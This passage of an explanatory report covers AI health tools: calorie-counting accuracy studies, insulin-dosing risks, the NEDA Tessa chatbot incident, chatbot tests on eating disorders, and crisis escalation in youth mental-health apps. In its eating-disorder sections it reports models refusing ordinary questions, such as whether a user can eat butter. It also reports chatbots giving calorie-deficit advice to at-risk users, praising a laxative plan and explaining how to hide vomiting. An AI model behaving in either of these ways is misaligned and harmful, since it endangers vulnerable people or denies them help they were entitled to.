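The success rates also need some caution because both groups had a programme. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, another systematic review, breaks the results down by target. Among those whose HbA1c started in the prediabetes range, 26.9% of each group achieved the 0.2-point reduction. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, through regression to the mean. More people lost at least 5% of their weight with human coaching (20.0% against 16.9%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The US National Institutes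 of Health funded the trial. Sweetch's maker was paid for providing the app but did not analyse the data, so the evidence is more independent than most company-run studies of wellbeing apps.

### Coaches that interpret steps and sleep

Some companies that sell fitness trackers now offer language-model coaches that discuss the user's exercise and sleep. Since tracking may help by itself, the fairest test would give everyone a tracker and randomly assign half of them the coach as well. The Sweetch trial did not make this comparison.

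*Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied a prototype of such a coach. KRIYA suggests a realistic range of daily steps based on factors such as sleep, weather and the user's timetable, and the user chooses a "comfort zone" instead of a single target. In the evening, it compares the day's steps with that range and offers possible reasons for any difference. A student who walked less than planned might learn that rain and a late lecture were likely causes, whereas an ordinary tracker would show only a missed goal.

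The team interviewed 18 college students who had tried KRIYA with invented data. Some said it made them curious about their habits instead of critical of themselves, but the same kind of reflection could feel like pressure, depending on its emotional framing. The students rated KRIYA fairly easy to use. The study did not measure whether anyone walked more or slept better, and the advice trial shows why even a coach that people like needs to be tested for such effects.

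## Photo calorie counters: the 2026 NIH accuracy test

Researchers can check a photo calorie counter's estimates against a kitchen scale, which makes these apps much easier to test than a wellbeing coach. In July 2026, a team from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that four popular apps underestimated the calories in meals by about a third.

### From a photo to a number

An app has to identify the food, estimate how much of it there is and work out what that amount contains. If Sam photographs a bowl of chicken curry, the app might identify chicken, rice and sauce, estimate their weights at 120, 200 and 100 grams, and multiply each weight by figures from a nutrition database. A vision-language model can also generate a calorie figure without the database, using patterns it learned in training.

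Naming the food is usually the easiest part. In *Are Vision-Language Models Ready for Dietary Assessment?*, the best of six models scored over 90% on photos of a single food. The models did worse at recognizing cooking styles and telling similar-looking foods apart, and such mistakes can cause large calorie errors. In *A comparative study of vision–language models for food ingredient recognition* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), one model misidentified cream as milk, an error of 380 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels). The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024) describes an evaluation of 18 nutrition apps and calls for better recognition of diverse diets.

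Portion size is harder to judge because a small plate seen from close up can look the same as a large plate seen from further away. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OmniFood-Bench*, tested six models and found average errors in weight of 47% to 75% for homemade and restaurant food, and up to 196% for raw fruit and vegetables. They suggest that a model cannot tell a cherry tomato from an ordinary one without an object to show the scale. Accuracy also fell sharply as the number of ingredients rose. The reference weights came from an existing dataset that the team only spot-checked, so some of the error may come from those weights. But *Predicting Postprandial Glycemic Response from Meal Images, Clinical Variables, and Gut Microbiome* (2026) also describes portion size as hard to determine reliably from ordinary photos. One app, SnapCalorie, uses the depth sensor in some iPhones to measure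 the food's volume, which should help with scale but cannot identify food hidden under sauce.

Some ingredients barely show in a photo. A tablespoon of oil adds about 120 kcal but hardly changes how a dish looks. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.1 correctly identified sweet and sour pork but estimated its carbohydrate at about 30 g. The dish actually contained over 80 g, largely because of sugar in the clear glaze. The model then advised a user with diabetes to eat it in moderation, when the correct advice was to avoid it.

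### Four apps and 102 weighed meals

The NIH team used meals from a study comparing a standard diet with a ketogenic one, which is very low in carbohydrate and high in fat. The study's kitchen weighs ingredients to a tenth of a gram. According to Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026), the researchers ran standardised photos of 102 meals through MyFitnessPal, Lose It!, Cal AI and Appediet, then compared the results with the meals' known contents.

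The meals averaged 918 kcal, and all four apps' estimates were too low. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) gives average errors ranging from about 250 kcal for the best app to nearly 345 kcal for the worst, or 27% to 38% of the average meal. Each app also missed about 30 g of fat per meal. At 9 kcal per gram, that is about 270 kcal, enough to account for most of the missing energy. Carbohydrate estimates were closer, and two apps had no significant error. In a follow-up with more than 200 other meals, the apps did worse on the ketogenic ones, which is consistent with their underestimating fat.

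These results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract. The meals all came from one research study, and ordinary diets may contain less hidden fat. Nobody corrected the apps' estimates. Aaron Hengist, one of the researchers, told people to be sceptical of the figures if they use an app "without adjusting the portions or entering the amounts of food", HealthDay (2026) reported. Someone who cooked the meal can enter how much oil they used, but photos taken in a dim restaurant are probably worse than the team's standardised ones.

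### Errors that users can and cannot correct

If an app misses a third of the energy in Sam's food and logs 2,000 kcal, Sam has really eaten 3,000. Adding a third to the logged total would give only 2,667, because the missing amount is a third of the 3,000 kcal Sam ate. With the best and worst average errors in the NIH test, a logged total of 2,000 kcal would mean Sam had eaten about 2,750 or 3,200 kcal, respectively.

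A constant error of this kind is misleading if Sam takes a calorie target from somewhere else. Someone who needs 2,500 kcal a day and logs 2,000 would expect to lose weight but would gain it. Sam can avoid this by using a bathroom scale to find a target that works with the app. If Sam logs 2,000 kcal a day for several weeks and stays the same weight, then a logged 2,000 is Sam's maintenance level, whatever the true figure is. To eat less, Sam can aim for a logged 1,700, which would be a real cut of 450 kcal.

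This only works if the app is wrong by about the same proportion each time, but the four apps' estimates were inconsistent from meal to meal, except for carbohydrate. Suppose an app puts a 700 kcal plate of rice and beans at 650, and a 900 kcal salad with cheese, nuts and dressing at 600. Sam picks the salad as the lighter lunch and eats 200 kcal more. From regular weigh-ins, Sam could eventually tell that the diet isn't working, but not which meals are responsible.

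Changing diets can mislead in the same way. Suppose Sam eats 3,000 kcal a day and the app misses 25% of it, so it logs 2,250. Sam then switches to a ketogenic diet with the same energy, and the app misses 40%, so it logs 1,800. The log shows a drop of 450 kcal a day, although Sam's energy intake hasn't changed.

### Newer models do better on average

The NIH result does not mean that every AI model misses a third of the calories in a photo. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (Li, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models in October 2026 on 802 meals from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia. Staff had weighed the food before and after each meal, so Li knew how much they served and how much people ate.

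Given only a photo of the full tray, four of the eight models came within 40 kcal of the energy served, on average. The least accurate model on this measure underestimated by 156 kcal, much less than any app in the NIH test did. The difference may come from the meals, since the Perth meals were smaller and probably less fatty, or from the models that the apps use.

Errors on individual meals were much larger. The table covers five of the eight models. The error per meal is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, as a percentage of the average energy eaten. The last column shows the range in which about 95% of daily errors should fall.

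| Model | Error per meal, one photo | Error per meal, before and after photos | Average daily error, both photos | Range of daily errors, both photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9% | 16.7% | −0.5% | −28% to +27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9% | 18.2% | +4.5% | −25% to +34% |
| GPT-6 astra | 27.6% | 19.0% | +7.6% | −27% to +42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 20.5% | +12.0% | −25% to +49% |
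| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7% | 24.9% | −12.0% | −53% to +29% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's calorie estimates were almost exactly right on average. But on a day when someone ate 2,000 kcal, its estimate could easily be anywhere from 1,440 to 2,540 kcal.

Averaging over a week should reduce the effect of daily errors. One person's daily errors with this model had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around that person's own average. If the errors are independent from day to day, the standard deviation of a seven-day average is 11 ÷ √7, or about 4 points. Each person's own average error would remain, but Sam can correct for it by watching body weight.

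An accurate average can also be a coincidence. With one photo, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average estimate was within 1 kcal of what people ate, because it underestimated the food served by 104 kcal per meal and people left 103 kcal on the tray. For someone who finishes every meal, its estimates would be about 100 kcal too low per meal.

The models' estimates also tended toward a typical meal, so they were too high on days when people ate little and too low on days when people ate a lot. If the same holds within one person's diet, a dieter who ate 20% less would see a cut of only 15% to 17% in the log and might wrongly conclude that the effort had failed. Every model also underestimated protein, especially in protein-rich meals.

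Li co-founded Link Heart, the nutrition software company that paid for the study. The meals and code are public, so others can check the results. The photos showed trays with a reference card in a study room, and Li warns that everyday photos may give different results.

### Adding photos, words and weights

A photo of the leftovers can improve calorie estimates, depending on how an app uses it. When Li had the models estimate the full and finished trays separately and subtracted one result from the other, six of the eight underestimated what people had eaten, because they still estimated hundreds of calories on nearly empty trays. Sending both photos in one request worked better, but much of the gain came from allowing for the average amount that people leave. Reducing each one-photo estimate by 13% achieved much the same, and compared with that, the second photo lowered the error by only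 another 2 to 4 percentage points. The second photo would help even less at home if people usually clear their plates.

Wang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on Nutrition5k, a public collection of photographed meals with known contents. For most models, adding a second photo of the same dish from another angle increased the share of ingredients they found by 2% to 9%, but slightly reduced the share of their answers that were correct.

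Wang and colleagues reported much larger calorie errors than Li. The best model they tested was off by 66% on average, and several were off by more than 100%. The models were older, but the two studies also calculated average error differently. Wang and colleagues averaged the percentage errors for individual dishes, while Li's table divides the total error by the total calories. If a model estimates a 20 kcal tomato at 60 kcal and an 800 kcal curry at 600 kcal, the individual errors are 200% and 25%, so the first method gives an average of 112.5%. The second gives 29%, because the model is wrong by 240 kcal out of 820. Small dishes with large percentage errors therefore count for much more in Wang's Nutrition5k results.

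Telling a model what is in a dish does not reliably improve its calorie estimate. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct ingredients, the average calorie error fell from 146% to 135% for Llama 4 Maverick but rose from 66% to 78% for Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, which had been the most accurate model. In *Machine Vision Models for Food Recognition and Portion Estimation*, Sultana (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models on 192 cafeteria meals and found that adding the day's menu improved estimates from both, though sauces remained difficult.

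Weights seem to make the biggest difference. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) used typed descriptions instead of photos. They gave the models exact descriptions of 124 invented meals, such as 80 g of wholewheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil, and compared the answers with clinicians' calculations. ChatGPT was within 10 g of carbohydrate on 98% of meals, and the other three on 89% to 91%. Typed descriptions remove the two steps that depend on the image, which suggests that much of the error with photos comes from judging amounts. An app user with a kitchen scale can therefore get much better results, but loses the convenience that made the app attractive.

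Specialised training is another option. *Food-R1* (2026) describes a model that was trained on several food tasks and had a lower average error on Nutrition5k than an earlier food model. But success on one set of photos may not carry over to another. Li fitted a simple correction to Nutrition5k and applied it to the Perth meals, where it made every model less accurate. A correction based on 20 of the Perth meals brought most models' average error closer to zero but did not reliably narrow the spread of errors.

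### Compared with diaries and dietitians

People are also poor at recording what they eat. Fitia's *How Accurate Are Apps That Calculate Calories From Photos?* (2026) cites research in which written food records missed 11% to 41% of energy, and photo-based methods about 20%. Fitia sells a calorie app, so it is a weak source for a comparison that favours photos. The researchers behind these figures measured how much energy people burned, which can reveal snacks they forgot or chose not to record. The NIH test measured errors only on photographed meals, so its results exclude the additional error from snacks a real user forgets to log.

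The Perth trial also tested four established ways of recording a day's food. Li derives approximate error ranges for these methods from the trial's published results. The ranges are shown here alongside the best AI model.

| Method | Average estimate, as a share of true energy | Approximate range of daily errors |
|---|---|---|
| Online recall questionnaire (Intake24) | 102% | −55% to +59% |
| Online recall questionnaire (ASA24) | 105% | −52% to +62% |
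| Interview, with photos as a reminder | 115% | −24% to +54% |
| Photo record analysed by trained staff | 101% | −28% to +31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both photos | 99.5% | −28% to +27% |

Li advises against ranking the methods, because the recall results came from different feeding days and possibly different people. Still, the best model's accuracy seems to be in the same range as that of trained staff working from photos, and its estimates are probably less erratic than those of people completing a questionnaire from memory. None of the four methods is quite the same as typing each meal into an app while eating it.

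Dietitians still had an advantage in a small Japanese test. *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) compared how well ten dietitians and ten AI tools estimated the contents of 15 weighed hospital meals from photos. The three best tools came within 3% of the true energy on average, close to the dietitians' 1%. But these tools overestimated fat by 24% to 30%, while the dietitians were within 5%. The comparison favors the AI tools, because the researchers picked these three for their accuracy on the same meals. It may also favor the dietitians, who worked at a hospital involved in the study and could have known how its kitchen cooks.

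The fat error is in the opposite direction from the NIH result. Both could occur if a model assumes that a dish contains the usual amount of fat, since it would guess too high for lean hospital food and too low for a ketogenic meal. An app's average error would then depend on what its user eats, and no single correction would suit everyone.

Companies and developers report more favourable comparisons. Carbsnap, which sells a carbohydrate-counting app, found that an OpenAI model beat people without dietetic training 70% of the time and dietitians 54% of the time, although the dietitians' median error was smaller than the model's. AJMC (2026) describes a nutrition tool that its developers tested on more than 15,000 meals from 24 countries. They found it at least as accurate as dietitians, particularly when the dietitians had no reference books.

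### Insulin doses

Carbohydrate estimates were the most accurate part of the NIH test, but errors in them can do the most harm. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to match the carbohydrate in each meal. Someone who needs one unit per 10 g would take four units for a sandwich containing 40 g. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, a seizure or death. Each dose depends on a single estimate, so being accurate on average over many meals doesn't prevent a wrong dose at one of them.

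Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a blogger's account of a preprint, shows how much these estimates can vary. The blogger sent 13 meal photos to four models, more than 500 times each, using a prompt adapted from an open-source insulin delivery system. For one photo of paella, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 g to 484 g of carbohydrate, a gap equivalent to almost 43 units of insulin. Most people would question 484 g, but they could easily miss a smaller error.

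Three models consistently estimated that a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate had about 28 g, which would mean an insulin dose 1.2 units too small. GPT-5.4's estimates averaged 74 g, which would mean a dose 3.4 units too large. If one unit lowers a person's blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L, the extra insulin would lower it by 8.5 mmol/L, which is more than a normal reading before a meal.

The models differed greatly in risk. On the five photos with the most reliable reference values, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have put the dose wrong by more than two units, while none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's would have. App users may not know which model produced their estimate. The errors are alarmingly large, but the test had few photos and no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models are worse than people at this task.

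The models' confidence scores had almost no relationship with accuracy. The tool that AJMC describes also gives a confidence score, which its developers consider essential for safe use in insulin decisions. The developers would need to show that this score is lower when the estimate is wrong.

Taking several photos of a meal may reveal some of the uncertainty in the estimates. For *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) collected two photos of each of 20 meals, differing in camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes, and asked two models about each photo 60 times. Estimates varied between photos of the same meal and between repeated answers about the same photo. GPT-5.1 varied more than the older GPT-4o, mainly because it was more sensitive to how the meal looked. The researchers suggest combining several photos or repeated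 answers. This would reveal varying estimates, as with the paella, but would miss a consistent error, as with the sandwich that three models got wrong almost every time. Two of the three researchers own shares in a start-up that hopes to sell this technology.

Developers are nevertheless building systems that use food photos to advise on insulin doses. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* describes one in which clinicians can still intervene. The system identifies the type of food with 94.9% accuracy, but a Gemini model estimates the amount, which is the less reliable step. According to Diabettech, the British diabetes technology network DTN-UK has warned that general-purpose models must never act as autonomous insulin calculators.

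Typing in food weights is safer than using a photo, but it isn't safe with every model. In Zagaroli and colleagues' test, Claude 4 Sonnet was wrong by more than 10 g on 46% of meals containing over 50 g of carbohydrate, compared with 4% for ChatGPT. For packaged food, the label is a better source than a photo or a chatbot.

### Weight and diet

Accuracy tests do not show whether photo logging changes what people eat or weigh. An inaccurate log might still help if taking the photo makes someone reconsider a second helping. It might also do harm if someone eats more because the calorie estimate is a third too low.

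Photo logging is quicker than typing, so people may keep it up for longer, but that would help only if it changed their diet. People used Limbic's app far more than a workbook but felt no better for it. A fair trial would assign some people to photo logging and others to a written food diary or regular weighing alone, then compare their weight a year later. Weight is a more objective outcome than a mood questionnaire, and the trial would work even if the calorie counts were wrong. Researchers would need to monitor participants for disordered eating, since Li warns that consistent errors in either direction could harm people at risk of it.

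## Tessa: dieting advice to people at risk of eating disorders

Even accurate calorie advice can harm someone at risk of an eating disorder. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, took down its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had recommended calorie deficits and weekly weighing. An earlier, scripted version of Tessa had slightly reduced women's concerns about their weight in a randomised trial. The company that ran Tessa added generative AI only after the trial.

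### The scripted version

Tessa delivered a CBT-based prevention programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Its eight conversations covered topics such as the thin ideal, critical comments and healthy eating. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues explain in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) that they used scripts partly to control what Tessa said.

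The scripts could still go wrong. When an early version asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The team changed the reply to a neutral thank-you, which still didn't challenge the goal. Over six months, seven team members spent up to 60 hours reading transcripts of Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users. They advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts after finishing a chatbot, because later changes can introduce new problems.

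*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a message was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped choose among replies that people had written, so it could pick the wrong reply but not invent a diet plan.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the Tessa group (d = 0.19), but depression, anxiety and belief in the thin ideal had not. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the waitlist group had remained free of one, about 89% of the Tessa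 group would have (plausible range 83% to 93%).

The team's screening excluded women who seemed to have an eating disorder already. It referred them to other sources of help, including NEDA's helpline.

### What changed, and who knew

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added generative AI to all its products, according to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. This meant Tessa could write answers that no clinician had seen. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reported that Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, described the change as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature".

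In March 2023, NEDA told volunteers that it would close its helpline after more than 20 years and expand its use of Tessa. It later said that these were separate decisions. Either way, people who already had an eating disorder, whom the team had sent to the helpline, were now more likely to talk to the chatbot.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 kcal a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 kcal. It also suggested weighing herself weekly and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, but warned against rapid weight loss and recommended professional advice, according to *National Eating Disorder Association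 shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA dismissed Maxwell's account and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's conversation, which began with a question any visitor might ask.

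Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA did know that Tessa had given diet advice. In October 2022, it forwarded screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Rauws says this text came from a script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's design, says her team didn't write it.

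Rauws also says that NEDA reported an unsuitable AI-generated answer in early 2023, but Thompson says she does not know which incident he means. If he is right, NEDA had seen the new feature fail months before Maxwell did. Either way, the October complaint gave both organisations a reason to test Tessa thoroughly. Regular transcript reviews like those Chan and colleagues recommended might have caught the problem.

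The best-known conversations with Tessa come from advocates and clinicians who were testing it. They show that it gave unsuitable advice, but not how many people at risk received such advice or whether it made anyone more ill.

Fitzsimmons-Craft is now leading a trial of another prevention chatbot, for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to Syfrah, a trial directory. Planned enrolment is 400 people, and like Tessa's trial, it excludes anyone who appears to have an eating disorder, according to Veeva's listing. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) instead tested a scripted chatbot on people waiting for eating disorder treatment.

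### Why ordinary advice can be harmful

Tessa's advice resembled standard guidance for adults who want to lose weight. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 experts for *From Symptoms to Systems*. One of them, Fitzsimmons-Craft, said that a chatbot's answer may suit the general population and still be "just wrong for this population". Another, Brittany Matheson, gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a poor choice for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one for someone with anorexia, who needs to eat more and to stop treating foods as forbidden.

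People with eating disorders often think in black and white, so they may treat a suggestion as a rule. Someone who burns 1,900 kcal a day and follows Tessa's advice to create a deficit of up to 1,000 could eat as little as 900 kcal. A person without an eating disorder might try this for a day, get hungry and stop, but someone with anorexia might take the hunger as a sign of success, keep going and set a lower target weight after reaching the first.

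Asking for weight-loss advice can be a symptom of an eating disorder. People with these disorders may see restricting food as part of who they are rather than as an illness, so their questions can sound like ordinary questions about health. A clinician who suspects a disorder might ask what makes the person anxious about eating instead of giving a calorie figure. A chatbot given only the question is likely to answer it. Winecoff and Klyman's experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. A ban on such advice would also affect people with a medical reason to lose weight.

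### Whether tracking causes disordered eating

People who track calories tend to report more symptoms of disordered eating in some surveys but not in others. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a systematic review, reports results as β, a standardised measure in which 0 means no association. The association between calorie-tracking apps and disordered eating was 0.43 in a study by Wallace but only 0.04 in a study by Simpson. In Simpson's study, however, the use of these apps accounted for about 3% of the variation in how much people restricted their eating.

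These studies cannot show that the apps caused the symptoms, because people who already want to restrict their food have a reason to download a calorie counter. Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 college women with eating disorders or symptoms of them. They described becoming fixated on numbers and said that the apps triggered or worsened their symptoms. Their accounts are good evidence that this happens to some people, but they don't show how often.

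Experiments are more reassuring about people at low risk. *Social media use and weight bias internalization* describes the design of the Tracking Our Lives trial, which enrolled 200 college women who had not tracked their diet in the past year. Women assigned to start tracking had no adverse psychological effects over one month, according to *Participant food tracking in psychiatric ketogenic metabolic therapy*. If the researchers divided the women evenly, the trial could usually detect an effect of about d = 0.4 but could easily miss one of 0.2. It also excluded anyone with a past or present eating disorder or a high symptom score, so it provides little evidence about people like those Eikey interviewed.

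There is longer-term evidence on weight tracking. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, an analysis of data from a 12-month trial, found that regular self-weighing did not contribute to disordered eating and was associated with healthier eating over time. The app limited its reminders to avoid overwhelming people. Although the trial was randomised, participants largely decided how regularly to weigh themselves, so those who found it distressing may have weighed themselves less often.

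Tracking can also be useful. Patel, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Self-Monitoring Strategies for Weight Loss in a Smartphone App*, call food tracking a valuable part of behavioural weight-loss treatment, though people tend to give it up quickly. Some apps use self-monitoring to treat eating disorders, including Recovery Record, which Tregarthen, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested in a randomised trial. What an app asks people to record, and how it responds, probably matters more than whether they keep a record.

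Tracking is therefore probably harmless for most adults without symptoms, at least in the short term. For people with an eating disorder, the best available evidence is their own reports of harm, because a trial that assigned them to count calories would be hard to justify ethically.

### How current chatbots respond to warning signs

Chatbots still miss the kind of risk that Tessa missed. In May 2026, the company mpathic released mPACT, a test in which clinicians write realistic conversations and score the models' replies. GeekWire reported that the models did worse on eating disorders than on the test's other two areas, suicide risk and misinformation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful replies about eating disorders, while GPT-5.2 was often supportive but the most likely to give risky information. Newer models have since replaced both.

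In one of these conversations, a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie. The model called this a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand. Another model explained how to conceal vomiting. These examples don't show how often such failures occur. mpathic disclosed in its press release that it works for several AI companies whose models it may have tested.

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's caution depends on what it is told about the user. They gave three open models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6) 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum, both alone and with short invented user profiles. Another model, Claude, scored each reply on seven kinds of risk, giving 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum of 14, so a reply with one high-risk rating and six low-risk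 ones scores 12 ÷ 14, or 86%.

High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question, even though many questions used language typical of eating disorder communities. When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, scores rose by 10 to 14 points. Many people who need this protection will not get it, because they don't recognise their illness or don't want to disclose it.

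The models also gave much less careful replies to heavier users. For the same question, replies to people with a high body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) scored about 15 points lower with Gemma and GLM and 25 points lower with Qwen. Fifteen points is roughly the difference between a low and a high rating on one of the seven risks. Some extra caution for thin users makes sense because further weight loss is more immediately dangerous for them, but people of any weight can have an eating disorder, and these questions came from a forum for people affected by eating disorders. Gaps by gender and race were generally under 5 points, and women and White users got the safer replies.

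A clinician who checked a sample agreed with 74% of Claude's ratings. When they differed, the clinician more often rated the risk higher, so Claude's ratings may understate the risk of the real replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft co-wrote the study and endorsed mPACT, so the two tests are not fully independent of each other or of Tessa's designers.

Refusing to answer is not an adequate solution. For *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues sent 11,712 prompts to three small models from 2024. When a user asked for something like a 1,000 kcal daily meal plan without mentioning an eating disorder, the models fully refused 0% to 16% of the time. But when a user disclosed an eating disorder and asked an ordinary question, such as whether they could eat butter, the models fully refused 46% to 94% of the time.

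A clinician on the team judged only 44.7% of a sample of 268 replies safe. Current models may do better, since those tested were older and much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots. The clinician rated every full refusal as safe, but someone with anorexia who asks about butter may need encouragement to eat it, and could take a refusal as confirmation that butter is dangerous. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted also wanted replies to balance safety with empathy.

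Users do not reliably notice bad advice. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), 26 people with eating disorders spent ten days using a chatbot designed to support recovery. Some of its replies were harmful, but participants didn't recognize the harm, partly because they trusted the chatbot.

### Screening and calorie limits in food apps

These tests covered chatbots, not photo calorie counters, so they do not show whether food apps screen users for eating disorders or refuse to set very low calorie targets. Both safeguards would have limits. The screening questionnaire that Tessa's team used identifies about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, in which people vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing. It also wrongly flags up to 22% of people without the disorder being screened for. App users might answer less honestly than research volunteers, especially if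 an honest answer would lock them out of the app.

A minimum calorie target would stop an app from recommending 800 kcal a day, but a user could still eat that little and see the daily total stay below the target. The app could respond to repeated low totals, though a photo counter might simply have underestimated the food. Weight would not reliably identify users at risk either, because someone can restrict food dangerously at a high BMI. Letting people record meals without seeing calories might be more promising, since the women Eikey interviewed described the numbers themselves as part of the problem.

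## Wysa and four youth apps: how they respond to a crisis

An app for general mental health can also miss an eating disorder or a suicidal crisis, and what happens next depends largely on whether a human finds out. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test five apps for its report *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). During simulated crises, two apps that schools provide put a real person on the phone. Wysa, which anyone can download, did not, and testers posing as teenagers could exit its crisis questions with one tap.

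### Five apps and 3,100 exchanges

Five researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps between January and April 2026, using test accounts for children aged 8 to 15. They covered 13 conditions and problems, including depression, psychosis, self-harm and attachment to the chatbot. Some test users stated a problem outright, while others revealed it gradually or said something alarming and then took it back. Psychiatrists at the Brainstorm Lab reviewed all the transcripts.

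Wysa, Earkick and Youper were consumer products, and none of them checked users' ages. Wysa reports more than 6 million users and accepts people from age 13, as Earkick did. Youper was meant for adults, although its App Store rating was 9+. Alongside and Sonar reach students through their schools. Alongside's chatbot is a cartoon llama called Kiwi, while Sonar has students text human coaches. Earkick and Youper disappeared before Common Sense Media published its ratings, which cover only the other three apps. The table shows the overall risk ratings and five of the eight categories behind them.

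| Risk rating | Sonar | Alongside | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Safety of children and teenagers | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Effectiveness | Low | Low | High |
| Human connection | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Use of data | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Transparency and accountability | Low | Low | Unacceptable |

The ratings partly reflect the assessors' values. Two of the eight categories directly reward human involvement, which favors services staffed by people. The effectiveness rating does not measure benefit. Sonar has no peer-reviewed studies but scored better than Wysa, which has dozens, partly because Sonar makes modest claims. The institute that ran the test takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. It says companies have no influence over its tests, scores or publications.

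This kind of testing can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The researchers chose what to write, used one account for most apps and published examples instead of failure rates. They also couldn't tell whether a real teenager would have called a hotline, or how users fared over time.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation means that the app passes a user at risk, such as a 15-year-old who types "I want to hurt myself" at eleven at night, to a person who can act.

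Wysa's consumer app responds to a possible crisis with a menu meant to check whether it is real. When testers chose "You misunderstood" from the menu, the app moved on to another topic and kept no record of the disclosure. If the student confirms the danger, the app can offer a hotline and help with a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The student still has to make the call, and nobody else learns of the danger.

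Alongside's chatbot starts in a similar way. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, describe the procedure that the app followed in 2024:

1. Software scans everything the student types for signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence or abuse.
2. If it finds any, the chatbot asks the student to confirm that there is a risk of serious harm.
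3. If the student says yes, the chatbot asks about severity, gives a crisis number such as 988 (the US suicide hotline) and helps write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the system emails and texts school staff.
4. If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the conversation within 24 hours.

A student can therefore deny being in danger as easily as in Wysa, but somebody checks. The check can take a day, which is a long time if the student is in danger.

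In Sonar, a coach is responsible for every message the student receives. The AI gives the coach background from earlier conversations, suggests replies and flags possible danger. Coaches complete 40 to 60 hours of training but are not licensed therapists. Licensed clinicians monitor the conversations. In a crisis, the coach keeps texting while staff notify the school and call the student's emergency contact, usually a parent. If nobody answers, Sonar calls the local authorities. Because a person makes these decisions, staff can decide not to call a parent when that seems unwise.

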